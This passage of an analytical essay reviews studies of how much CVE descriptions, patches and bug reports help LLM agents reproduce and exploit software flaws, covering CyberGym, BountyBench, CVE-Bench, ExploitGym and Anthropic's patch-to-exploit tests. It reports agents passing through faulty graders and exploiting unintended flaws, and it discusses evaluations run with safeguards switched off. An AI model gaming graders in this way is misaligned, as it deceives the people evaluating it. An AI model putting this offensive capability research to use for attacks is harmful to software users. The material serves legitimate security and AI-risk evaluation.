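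The 11 flaws for which Rohlf found public exploits may not be the same 11 that became public after the cutoff. Because the agent exploited 13 flaws, at least two of its successes were on flaws for which he found no public exploit. One of those may be the database timing attack, which had been in the academic literature for seven years. Copying could therefore explain nearly all of the results. However, Rohlf did not say when the exploits went online, and a few may have appeared after the team ran its tests. The newest flaws on the list became public in mid-March, less than a month before the paper.

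The paper itself offers some support for Rohlf. The team blamed one failure on a "detailed description" in Chinese, but CVE descriptions are in English, so the agent must have been given some other text. Rohlf took it to be the project's own advisory. If he was right, the agent was working from linked material at least some of the time. He also doubted that the language caused the failure, because GPT-4 explained the same advisory to him in detail, including its code sample.

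Other results are harder to explain if the agent simply copied exploits. It failed in more than half of its attempts on flaws it could exploit, which is odd if it had a working exploit of a few lines. Rohlf answered that it still relied partly on brute force after it had the right steps. The nine weaker models used the same framework and exploited nothing, so they couldn't do the task even if it was mostly a matter of finding an exploit and running it. They may have lacked only the general skill of operating a browser and a terminal.

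Rohlf also tried the test he thought the team should have run. He gave GPT-4 only the CVE description of the container escape, and it failed. He thought it failed because the description leaves out a specific detail that the attack requires and the public exploits include.

One failure is weak evidence, given that the agent failed in 60% of its attempts even with web access. Rohlf didn't say how many times he tried or whether GPT-4 had a terminal. An agent with a terminal and a live target might have found the missing detail by trial and error. But his explanation for the failure deserves more weight, because he identified a detail that the agent must have got from somewhere. The agent needed fewer actions on this flaw than on any other, which fits slightly better with looking the detail up than with working it out.

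This weakens what had seemed the clearest case in the experiment. GPT-4 cannot have memorised the attack in training but may have read it online during the test.

Transcripts of the attempts would probably settle the matter, but the team did not publish its prompts, its code or the model's outputs. OpenAI had asked the team not to release the prompts, and the team offered them only on request. The paper also doesn't report how often the agent used web search. Rohlf complained that he also couldn't tell whether the agent had been able to read the vulnerable software's source code, which might have helped it. He thought publishing everything would have put nobody at risk. Months later, a researcher quoted by Gregory (2024) in an article for IBM still wondered whether the agent had worked without any human intervention.

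### What copying would mean for the argument

Even if Rohlf was right about every success, and the agent only found published exploits and ran them, it would still have gained a dangerous ability without a new skill, so the reply to the sceptic holds. Running a published exploit is an especially clear case of information being enough.

The agent's success also depended on the description. Fang and colleagues report removing only the description, which suggests that the agent could still search the web. If so, the public exploits were available to it in both conditions, yet it rarely used them unless it had the description and so knew what to look for.

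The experiment seemed to show that GPT-4 was skilled enough to exploit a flaw from its CVE description. If Rohlf was right, it shows only that GPT-4 could use the description to find a published exploit and follow it. The agent may have had a complete exploit available for most of these flaws.

If an agent needs only a description of a flaw, every new advisory creates a risk on the day it comes out. If it needs a published exploit, the risk begins when somebody publishes one. In that case, researchers could protect people by withholding exploit code until most users have installed the fix. They could not withhold the descriptions as well, because users need them.

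Rohlf and the team agreed on more than his title suggests. Kang told Dark Reading that the agent did not unlock anything an expert human couldn't do, and Rohlf warned against confusing what AI can do with what can be done only with AI. An expert who can find a short exploit online can also run it without an agent, so the agent mainly adds speed and scale. That is a good reason to think GPT-4 made the world only a little more dangerous in 2024. But it does not support the sceptical argument, which is about what abilities the model itself can gain after training.

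Rohlf went further and said it was a false narrative that AI models are dangerous for cyber security and need controls. He limited this claim to the models of the time, and later models have made it outdated. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had autonomously built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox security patches.

### Later tests and the open web

The four authors do not seem to have replied to Rohlf directly. Neither *CVE-Bench* nor the final version of the group's next paper cites him. But the group did change how it ran its experiments.

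In June 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested teams of agents that had no descriptions of the flaws (*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*). They wrote that they had "manually ensured" that the agents did not search for the vulnerabilities. For comparison, they also ran the original single agent with and without descriptions on a new set of flaws, all from after the model's cutoff. The ratios they give imply that it exploited about 74% of the flaws with descriptions and 20% without, a gap of less than fourfold. They did not say whether they also kept this agent from searching, so the comparison doesn't answer Rohlf's objection.

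In the final version of that paper, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) wrote that the original agent received the "vulnerable endpoints" along with the description. An endpoint is an address at which a program accepts requests, so the agent knew where on the website to attack. The April 2024 paper mentions only the CVE description. If the agent also had the endpoints in that experiment, part of its 87% success rate came from information that an attacker with only the CVE record might not have.

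*CVE-Bench* comes closer to the test Rohlf wanted. It runs the software in an isolated sandbox, and in its one-day setting the agent gets the official description of the flaw. The best agent, using the newer GPT-4o, exploited 25% of the flaws within five attempts, compared with 13% for the best agent without a description. Both the 25% success rate and the roughly twofold gap are far below the 2024 figures. The lower scores can't be attributed to the sandbox alone, because *CVE-Bench* also contains only critical flaws and limits each run to 30 steps.

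Work outside the group also suggests that a hint well short of a finished exploit can help. In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) had GPT-4-Turbo try to gain administrator rights on deliberately insecure Linux machines. High-level guidance raised its success rate from 66% to 83% in one comparison.

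## How much each kind of information helps

A CVE description contains several kinds of information, so an experiment that either supplies or withholds the whole text can't show which part helped. Two benchmarks from 2025, CyberGym and BountyBench, test the same agent with increasing amounts of information. A third, CVE-Bench, tests agents with and without a description, and its result fits least well with the view that information matters a great deal.

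### Seven grades of information

An agent might learn any of the following about a flaw, from least to most helpful.

| Grade | What the agent learns | Fact or procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The software has some flaw worth attacking | Fact |
| Type | The general kind of mistake, such as a missing permission check | Fact, though it may bring familiar attacks to mind |
| Location | The file, function or web address with the flaw | Fact |
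| Cause | What the code does wrong there, and under what condition | Fact |
| Crash trace | Which functions the program was running when it crashed | Fact, but it shows part of the route to the flaw |
| Patch | The lines that the maintainers changed | Fact about the code, and a procedure only for repairing it |
| Working example | An input or list of steps that triggers the flaw | Procedure |

Agents in zero-day tests already have the first grade of information, that a flaw exists, because the testers ask them to attack software with a known flaw. A real attacker who picks a program at random may be looking for a flaw that isn't there.

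In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the ways true information can do harm. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without details, such as the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb. A data hazard is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An attention hazard arises when pointing to something already known increases the risk. Under this classification, the existence of a flaw is mostly an attention hazard, its type is an idea hazard, and everything from its location onwards is a data hazard.

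Bostrom puts a genetic sequence, which is a fact, in the same category as a blueprint, which is closer to a set of instructions, so his categories don't separate facts from procedures. They are more helpful for judging what an attacker could do without the text. An attacker can guess a general idea, or try several in turn, but can't guess a specific detail as easily.

A flaw's location takes few words to state but a long time to find. The median program in CyberGym has 387,491 lines of code in 1,117 files. A six-digit number can identify any one of those lines, and knowing the right file would typically leave only a few hundred lines to read.

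### CyberGym's four levels

Wang and colleagues took CyberGym's 1,507 flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds automatically generated inputs to open-source programs until something crashes. They had GPT-4.1 turn maintainers' notes on each fix into descriptions, then checked the wording by hand. They dropped flaws whose notes did not indicate roughly where the problem was and what caused it. The descriptions have a median length of 24 words, but they usually cover a flaw's type, location and cause together.

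The following results are for GPT-4.1 running in a general-purpose coding agent called OpenHands, and they count only crashes that the fix prevents.

| Level | What the agent gets | Success rate | Flaws reproduced (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The unrepaired source code | 3.5% | 53 |
| 1 | The same, plus the description | 9.4% | 141 |
| 2 | The same, plus the crash trace | 13.1% | 197 |
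| 3 | The same, plus the patch and the repaired code | 17.1% | 258 |

The model is the same at every level, and the margin of error on each score is less than two percentage points, so the increases are unlikely to be luck. The description helped most, multiplying the success rate by 2.7, while the trace and the patch each added about four percentage points.

In one successful run, the agent had a 17-word description that named a function in an image-processing program and a length check the function should have made. The agent searched the code for the function's name, read the surrounding lines, and found a sample image of the right format among the project's test files. It then built a small file of its own. The first version did nothing, but the second crashed the program. Without the description, the agent would not have known what to search for.

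The level 0 score slightly understates what the agent could do without help, because Wang and colleagues separately counted inputs that crash both versions of the program. Such an input reveals a different flaw or shows that the fix was incomplete. The agent produced slightly more of these at level 0 than at level 1 because it was freer to explore.

The results for recent flaws are less clear. Of the 142 flaws published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the agent reproduced five without a description and eight with one. If descriptions had helped as much as they did with older flaws, it would have reproduced about 14. Perhaps a description helps partly by reminding the model of something it read in training. But the numbers are small, and Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between older and newer flaws at level 1 for any of the four models they checked. Moving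 known flaws into different programs is a more direct way to rule out memory. Cyber LLM Benchmark Hub's *ZeroDayBench* (2026) does this with 22 flaws and five grades of information, although its agents have to find and repair the flaws rather than exploit them.

Each CyberGym level includes everything from the level below, so the order affects how much each item appears to help. A crash trace gives the source file and line number of every function involved, which overlaps with the location information in the description. If the agent had received the trace first, the description might have added much less. The levels also don't match what an attacker has on the day a fix comes out. The attacker can read the patch but won't have a crash trace unless someone has published an input that causes the crash.

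Extra effort can replace some of this information. Wang and colleagues ran four agent programs at level 1, all using GPT-4.1, at an average cost of about $2 per flaw for each agent. The best agent reproduced 9.4% of the flaws, but the four together reproduced about 18%, slightly more than a single agent did with the crash trace and the patch. An attacker without the patch could therefore have done about as well by spending four times as much.

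Even at level 3, the agent failed on 83% of the flaws. It had been told where each flaw was, what caused it and how the maintainers had fixed it, but it still had to build an input that would get through the rest of the program to the faulty line. The level 1 results suggest that building the input was often the hard part. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 43.5% of the flaws for which OSS-Fuzz's own input was shorter than ten bytes, but on only about 6% of those for which it was longer than 100 bytes, which make up about two thirds of the benchmark.

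### BountyBench and the value of a full report

Many organisations pay outsiders to report flaws in their software. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, collected 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems that had earned rewards of this kind. They tested agents with four amounts of information:

1. No information about the flaw.
2. Its type, taken from a standard list called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE).
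3. Its type and the title of the original report.
4. The full report.

Agents had up to three attempts at each task. The table compares the two extremes. The custom agents are simple loops that the researchers built, and the costs are for all 40 tasks.

| Agent | Success with no information | Success with full report | Cost with no information | Cost with full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | $185 | $40 |
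| Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | $123 | $34 |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | $70 | $15 |
| Custom agent with o3-high | 0% | 37.5% | $368 | $196 |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55.0% | $44 | $5 |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 | 2.5% | 40.0% | $66 | $10 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | 5.0% | 67.5% | $203 | $63 |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | $115 | $20 |

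The eight agents together succeeded on 13 of 320 tasks without information and 150 of 320 with the full report, more than eleven times as many. Every agent improved a great deal. The two Codex agents' scores may somewhat understate their skill, because they refused in 14.1% and 11.2% of cases on safety grounds.

Costs also fell at each step. The five custom agents, whose costs the researchers could measure exactly, spent $796 on tokens with no information, $711 with the type, $657 with the type and title, and $295 with the full report. The cost per success fell from about $199 to about $3. Part of the saving probably comes from skipped attempts, since an agent that succeeds on its first attempt doesn't need the other two.

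Knowing only the type of flaw seems to have helped only modestly. The total reward for the flaws agents found rose from $9,700 to $18,705, counting a flaw once for each agent that found it. But rewards vary so widely that a single flaw with a large reward can shift the total, and the total fell for two of the eight agents. Zhang and colleagues report many ties between agents at the two lowest grades of information and clearer differences above them, which suggests that most agents still scored low when they knew only the type.

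Keeping a flaw's type secret would protect very little, because an attacker can run an agent with one type after another. Zhang and colleagues point out that this amounts to spending more computing power on the search. The CWE list of types has fewer than 1,000 entries, and the 40 flaws in their study cover 27 of them. At the custom agents' average cost of about $3.60 per task, trying all 27 on one target would cost a little under $100.

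A title can reveal much more. A flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let users delete other organisations' projects. The report was titled "idor bug to delete any org project in lunary-ai/lunary". ("IDOR" is a common name for a flaw in which software fails to check whether a user may access the item she asks for.) This title identifies both the target and the effect of an attack, and the custom agent with Claude 3.7 succeeded with only the title and the flaw's type.

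The jump to the full report is harder to interpret because the agent was given other help at the same time. These reports normally include steps to reproduce the flaw, so the agent received a procedure as well as facts. Along with the report, it got a program that checked for one particular successful attack, and any details that attack required, such as the identifier of the project to delete in the Lunary task. The agent with no information had to choose its own target and judge whether it had succeeded.

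Zhang and colleagues found, though, that the reports often left out steps and were hard to follow, and adding a system or task to the benchmark took the team up to tens of hours. Many of the agents' successes must therefore have involved filling in gaps. Still, the elevenfold increase is better evidence for the value of instructions, a defined target and a way to check the result than for the value of a short advisory.

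### CVE-Bench and the small gap

A description seems to have made the least difference in CVE-Bench. The best scores Zhu and colleagues reported were 13% without a description and 25% with one. That is a difference between five flaws and ten, which chance could plausibly produce.

A text that says where a flaw is saves less work when an agent has a tool that can find the flaw by itself, as some of the agents did. One system, a team of specialised agents, used sqlmap, a standard program that automatically finds and exploits database injection flaws. Getting into the database accounted for 68% of the team's successes when it had no description of the flaw and 30% when it had one.

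The descriptions also leave out a lot. The official description of a flaw in Tutor LMS, a plugin for WordPress websites, attributes the flaw to a missing permission check on "multiple functions" but doesn't name them. When Zhu and colleagues built an exploit for this flaw, they used the patch to find the right web address. Their agents didn't have the patch, and Zhang and colleagues note that CVE-Bench doesn't provide the source code either.

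AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, did better without descriptions because it found easier flaws than the listed ones. Most attackers would be just as happy with an easier flaw, so a test that counts only the listed flaw will exaggerate how much they gain from an advisory.

The point applies mainly to badly protected software. The target in Zhu and colleagues' main example was a small payroll program. Its listed flaw was on an inner page, but its login form had an easier one. A well-maintained program may have no easier flaw, so a newly announced one may be the only way in.

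The example is also unreliable. The researchers use it in the results section to explain AutoGPT's success without a description, but in their detailed account of the same attack, AutoGPT had a description. They also later discovered that their copy of the payroll program let anyone open the administrator's page without logging in.

### Which CVE-Bench figures stand

The paper is inconsistent about its main result. The introduction gives 13% as the best score with a description, while the results caption and the conclusion give 13% as the best score without a description and 25% as the best with one. The abstract mentions only 13%, without naming a setting, and summaries elsewhere repeat that figure. The second version is the better reading because it appears next to the results and again in the conclusion.

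However, both figures come from a grading system that let some failed attacks pass. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, describe the errors they found when they checked the benchmark against a list of common mistakes in testing agents:

- In nine tasks, an agent could pass by including a delay command in a database query, even if the database never executed it.
- In three tasks, the agent had to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but it could pass by contacting the server directly.
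- In two tasks, the grader treated a failed login as a successful one.

Correcting the first error reduced agents' success rates by up to 32.5%, and correcting the second reduced them by up to 10%. Either these percentages have a base other than the benchmark's 40 tasks, or they include ordinary variation between runs. As percentage points across all 40 tasks, they would mean drops of 13 and four tasks, but the first correction affected only nine tasks and the second only three.

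The 13% and 25% are probably both too high, but the announcement of version 2.0 has no corrected scores for the two settings, so there is no sound way to adjust them. According to Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, version 2.1.0 in January 2026 changed one of the eight outcomes that count as a success, so scores from different versions aren't comparable.

The errors may also have made the gap look smaller. An agent can pass by accident with or without a description, and false successes in both settings bring the scores closer together in relative terms. If two of the five successes without a description and two of the ten with one were false, the true counts would be three and eight, and the ratio would rise from 2 to 2.7. The true ratio could be higher still if more of the false successes came from the setting without a description. This is possible because the agent team relied more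 on database attacks there, and the worst grading error involved those attacks.

CVE-Bench is reasonable evidence that some agents can attack weak websites without being told about a particular flaw, but it doesn't reliably show how much a description of the flaw helps.

### Why the gap varies

The four experiments give very different answers to what sounds like the same question.

| Test | Without information | With information | Ratio | What the agent received | What counted as success |
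|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 15 flaws | 7% | 87% | 13 | CVE description, with web search | Exploiting the listed flaw |
| BountyBench, average of eight agents | 4% | 47% | 11.5 | Full report, a checking program and other details | With the report, one particular attack; without it, an attack on any recorded flaw or serious damage to the system |
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 at level 1 | 3.5% | 9.4% | 2.7 | Short description and source code | A crash that the fix prevents |
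| CVE-Bench, best agents, original grading | 13% | 25% | 2 | CVE description | Any of eight harmful outcomes |

A simple model accounts for much of this variation. Let *e* be the share of flaws that an agent can exploit once it has the information, and let *f* be the share of those that it would also find and exploit unaided. Let *a* be the share of tasks that it solves in some other way when it has no information, for example by using an easier flaw. Then:

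success with information = e

success without information = f × e + a

gap = e × (1 − f) − a

The gap is largest when an agent is good at exploiting flaws, bad at finding them, and can't succeed by any other route. The 2024 experiment came close to this. With the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited most of the flaws. Without them, it identified a third and exploited one. Only the listed flaw counted, so no other route could succeed and *a* was zero. AutoGPT's result on CVE-Bench is what the model predicts when *a* is large. The gap is negative if an agent gains more from easier flaws than it loses by not knowing about the listed one.

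CyberGym has a small gap in percentage points because *e* was low, meaning that GPT-4.1 could reproduce few of the flaws even with a description. CyberGym's ratio is also fairly small, which is more surprising because the programs have hundreds of thousands of lines. If *a* was close to zero, *f* was about 37%, so the agent could find more than a third of the flaws it could reproduce at all. These were probably the easiest flaws in the benchmark, where a short malformed input can cause a crash. An agent can come across such an input without knowing exactly where the flaw is.

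A CVE description that names no function and a report with numbered steps have very different effects on *e*, but the model treats both simply as "information". None of the three benchmarks supplies a flaw's location alone or its cause alone, so they can't show which matters more. Comparing two tests is even less informative, because the flaws, the tools and the number of attempts differ as well as the text.

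The gap should also change as models improve. Information doesn't help much if a model is too weak to use it. The gap is widest for a somewhat stronger model, which can exploit many flaws that it couldn't have found on its own. If models then become good at finding flaws too, the gap will narrow.

All four comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by depthfirst, reports that several companies now claim more than 90% at level 1, which would leave less than ten percentage points for crash traces and patches to add. Zhang and colleagues had expected agents to master the tasks with full reports first, after which the tasks with little information would distinguish better agents from worse ones.

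## The same information given to different models

Most of the experiments so far kept the agent the same and changed what it could read. Researchers can also give several models the same text and compare what they do with it. One model can turn a patch into a working attack within an hour while another makes no progress, so the result depends on the model as well as the text.

### Anthropic's study of published patches

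In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested six of the company's Claude models on 18 recent patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Each model could use a command line and a text editor, but not the internet. It received the changed lines of code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers withheld the advisory text and the test Mozilla's developers had written for the fix, which could have shown how to trigger the flaw. Each model had three attempts per flaw to make the unpatched engine crash, and then three attempts to turn each crash into an exploit.

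The second half of the study used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. They date from January and February 2026, after every model's training data ended. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models received the compiled program before and after the fix, a rough reconstruction of its code, and a list of the functions that had changed. This time, they also received Microsoft's advisory. A full exploit had to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

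| Result | Weaker models | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws turned into a crash (of 18) | Opus 4.5: 2 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox flaws turned into an exploit (of 18) | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6: 1 each; others: 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Windows flaws turned into a crash (of 21) | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7: 13 each | 15 | 18 |
| Windows flaws turned into full control (of 21) | 0 | 0 | 8 |

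The models differ much more in exploits than in crashes. Mythos Preview crashed Firefox with about a quarter more of the flaws than Opus 4.8 did, but it exploited four times as many. On Windows, Sonnet 4.6 used the material to trigger 13 of the 21 flaws but got no further with any of them. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 built most of the pieces of an exploit but failed to combine them.

Eight exploits against two is a small sample, but an earlier test makes it unlikely that the difference was luck. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to exploit a set of flaws in Firefox 147, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the company repeated the experiment.

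Mythos Preview was also more reliable. Xiao and colleagues gave three of the models 50 attempts to crash Firefox with each flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded all 50 times on seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. The best-of-three figures therefore understate how much an attacker limited to one attempt would gain from the stronger model.

It produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes, its first exploit in just under an hour, and all eight exploits in roughly 12 hours. The fix for the flaw behind the first exploit had appeared in Mozilla's public code 18 days before Mozilla released it to users. On Windows, the first crash took 31 minutes and all 18 took less than six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200. The eight full exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

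The danger of a published flaw depends on who is reading about it. Microsoft's advisories rated exploitation as less likely or unlikely for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14, and it gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. Xiao and colleagues think the ratings assume a human attacker.

Anthropic tested its own models and has a commercial interest in showing that they are powerful. The grading left little room for favouritism, because a Firefox exploit had to read a random secret and the graders reran each Windows exploit on a fresh machine. But the researchers chose the flaws. They also tested the JavaScript engine by itself, so a full attack on a browser would take further work. They didn't run the models without the patches, so the study can't show how much the patches contributed.

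The researchers switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. The difference can be large. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests models on finding and repairing flaws and counts refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 55% on it with ordinary access and 75% under what appears to be Anthropic's programme for approved security researchers.

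### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that allows a comparison of models from several companies on 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it, but not the patch. The agent had one attempt of up to two hours to turn that input into an exploit that could read a protected secret. An AI judge then checked whether the exploit used the flaw the agent had been shown.

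Since the agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw, it can skip searching for the flaw and the first stage of the attack. The scores therefore mostly measure skill at building exploits. The researchers first ran the tasks with standard defences off, then repeated the successful ones with them on.

| Model | Developer | Exploits (of 898) | Share | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
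| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 157 | 17.5% | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 120 | 13.4% | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 54 | 6.0% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 15 | 1.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 12 | 1.3% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 7 | 0.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | Zhipu AI | 4 | 0.4% | 0 |

With the same material, the best model built almost 40 times as many exploits as the worst. The academic members of the team designed the benchmark, but Anthropic helped to run Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview received instructions that the other models did not. GPT-5.5 also did well, which is some evidence that the gap between models is not an artefact of Anthropic's methods.

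A model can score low for reasons other than a lack of skill. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 partly because it often judged that the flaw was not exploitable and stopped early. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 refused 23. When the researchers turned OpenAI's usual safety filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88% of its attempts before it used any tools, and none of the rest made any progress.

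With six hours per task instead of two, the weaker model, Opus 4.6, still stopped improving after about half an hour, at roughly 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview kept finding new ones well after two hours.

These results also suggest that there is no clear threshold of skill above which information suffices. With such a threshold, the strongest model would exploit every flaw that the others could. GPT-5.5 exploited 26 flaws that no other model did, but the weaker models exploited four that both leading models failed to exploit. Luck probably accounts for some of this, since each model had only one attempt per task. Still, a model's general skill predicts how many flaws it will exploit much better than it predicts which ones.

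Newer models do better. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI reports scores of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model it released to selected customers in November 2026, and 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

Scores from different announcements are hard to compare, though. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports 39.5% for the still older GPT-5.5-Cyber, yet OpenAI's *expanding daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* ranks GPT-5.6 Cyber above that model. Different time limits may explain the discrepancy. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 25% with two hours per task and 35% with six.

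### CyberGym scores since 2025

CyberGym has been public for longer, so it better shows how quickly models have improved. The table combines level 1 scores (source code plus a short description) from depthfirst, Neowin, the comparative assessment, Wizwand's collection of published scores (*Security Analysis on CyberGym*), and Ding and Wu's *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026).

| Date | Model | Level 1 score | Source |
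|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | depthfirst |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.6% | Wizwand |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | depthfirst |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | Neowin |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | Neowin |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | Neowin |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment* |
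| November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 85.3% | Ding and Wu |

The dates are those of the reports, and some of the models are older. Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade site, warns that the scores in the original CyberGym paper come from a 300-task subset, while the Mythos Preview score covers all 1,507 tasks. If Sonnet 4 was also tested on the subset, its score has a margin of error of about four percentage points, far smaller than the 65-point rise that followed.

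The software around the model is a bigger complication. Wizwand lists GPT-5 at 39.4% with one agent program and 60.2% with another, even though the second run used a lower reasoning setting. Some of the rise since 2025 may therefore come from better agent programs rather than better models.

Scores near the top are less informative than they seem because some tasks have inconsistent materials. Ding and Wu audited all 1,507 tasks and found this problem in 338 (22.4%). In 205 tasks, a flaw that fits the description remains in the supposedly fixed version, so a correct answer can crash both versions and be marked wrong. In another 110, the description and patch point to a different flaw from the one in the benchmark's crash report.

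An agent can also pass by triggering the wrong flaw. Ding and Wu checked the 1,286 inputs with which GLM-5.3 had passed. They judged that 89 triggered a different flaw and that ten more lacked enough evidence to tell. If those 99 don't count as passes, the score falls from 85.3% to 78.8%. The checks relied heavily on another language model, so the corrected score is only an estimate. depthfirst, which sells security software, thinks the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark.

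The faulty tasks also accidentally test how bad information affects a capable model. GLM-5.3 passed 90% of the tasks with consistent materials but only 64% of those whose description pointed to the wrong flaw. In 40% of its passes in the second group, it used a flaw other than the intended one. The two groups may differ in difficulty, but the result suggests that even a strong model relies on an accurate description.

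### Open models on a single graphics card

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it without the developer's safeguards. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model matches what the best closed models could do about half a year earlier. That fits the table, where GLM-5.3 reaches the level of Mythos Preview seven months later.

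Much smaller open models can now do some of this work. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested 12 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, each small enough to run on one graphics card. They gave every version the same ten CyberGym tasks, three times each, with the level 1 description and no internet access. The agents succeeded in 211 of 360 runs. Every open model in the 2024 experiment scored zero, but that experiment required full exploits, and two of the ten CyberGym tasks accept almost any input.

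Six of the tasks were fairly easy, and even the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), succeeded in 14 of its 18 runs on them. The other four separated the models sharply. The Qwen 3.5 versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters never solved any of the four. The 27-billion-parameter model improved between generations 3.5 and 3.6, but its uncompressed form did no better in 3.8:

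| Qwen generation (27 billion parameters) | Successful runs on the four hard tasks (of 12) |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 |
| 3.6 | 4 |
| 3.8 | 4, or 8 in a compressed version that runs faster |

Speed accounts for part of the last figure. Seven of the 12 runs with the uncompressed model hit the two-hour limit, and two of the four extra successes would not have finished in time at that model's slower speed.

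García-Carrasco and colleagues also read individual runs to see why agents failed. In almost every run they examined, including the failures, the agent named the faulty function and the missing check within the first few messages. The agents failed later, when they had to build a file that would reach that function. In one task, the files needed a particular first byte for the program to recognise their format. In 13 of the 36 runs the agent never got this byte right, and all 13 failed. One agent submitted 243 different files with the same wrong byte. Another inspected its own output after 27 failures, noticed the mistake and succeeded on the next try.

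This is good evidence for the sceptic's distinction between facts and skills. The agents had learned from the description what was wrong with the program, and they restated it correctly, but they lacked the skill to build the right file or the habit of checking their own work.

### Weak and strong models, with and without the text

None of these studies ran its models both with and without the information. Wang and colleagues designed ExploitGym so that testers can withhold the description or the crashing input, but they gave both to every model. The 2024 experiment still comes closest to a full comparison of two kinds of model under two conditions.

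| | Without the description | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| Weak models (GPT-3.5 and eight open models) | Presumably 0% | 0% |
| Strong model (GPT-4) | 7% | 87% |

A model that exploits none of 15 flaws after reading about them is very unlikely to exploit any without that information, so 0% is a safe guess for the empty cell.

If the model and the description contributed separately, their effects would add up. Starting with a weak model that lacks the description, supplying the description adds nothing, and switching to GPT-4 without it adds seven percentage points. Doing both would then give a success rate of 7%, but it gave 87%, so the other 80 points appear only when a capable model has the description.

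Whether a model is weak or strong depends on the task. Given the same documents, Sonnet 4.6 belongs in the bottom row for crashing Windows and in the top row for taking control of it. An advisory can therefore help a model a great deal with one task and not at all with another.

A model that scores zero may also have made progress. The small Qwen models reached a correct diagnosis on tasks they never solved, and a person with the missing skill could take over from there. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about skilled attackers, who could finish an exploit that an agent had only partly built.

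A description of a flaw helps most at the level of ability GPT-4 had in 2024, and the strongest models may already be moving past that level. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 read the secret in 90 tasks by using a different flaw from the one the testers had supplied, and Mythos Preview did so in 69. But Opus 4.6 also used a different flaw in 21 of the 36 tasks where it reached the secret, so doing this isn't purely a sign of a stronger model. Some of the programs probably had other flaws that were easier to exploit.

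### Where the skill came from

Mythos Preview could already build exploits when the test began, so it did not learn how from the 18 Firefox patches. Opus 4.5 had the same patches and could not build exploits. Xiao and colleagues gave the models the same tools and budget, so the difference must come largely from training.

Developers change many things between releases, so comparing one release with the next doesn't show what kind of training mattered. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison because it tests a model before and after further training on examples of exploit work. Before the training, the model could at best reproduce a flaw. Afterwards it could build some of the intermediate pieces of an exploit, but it still never achieved full control.

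OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 Cyber specifically for exploit development and reports that it outscores GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym. That comparison is harder to interpret because GPT-5.6 Cyber also carries out requests that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses.

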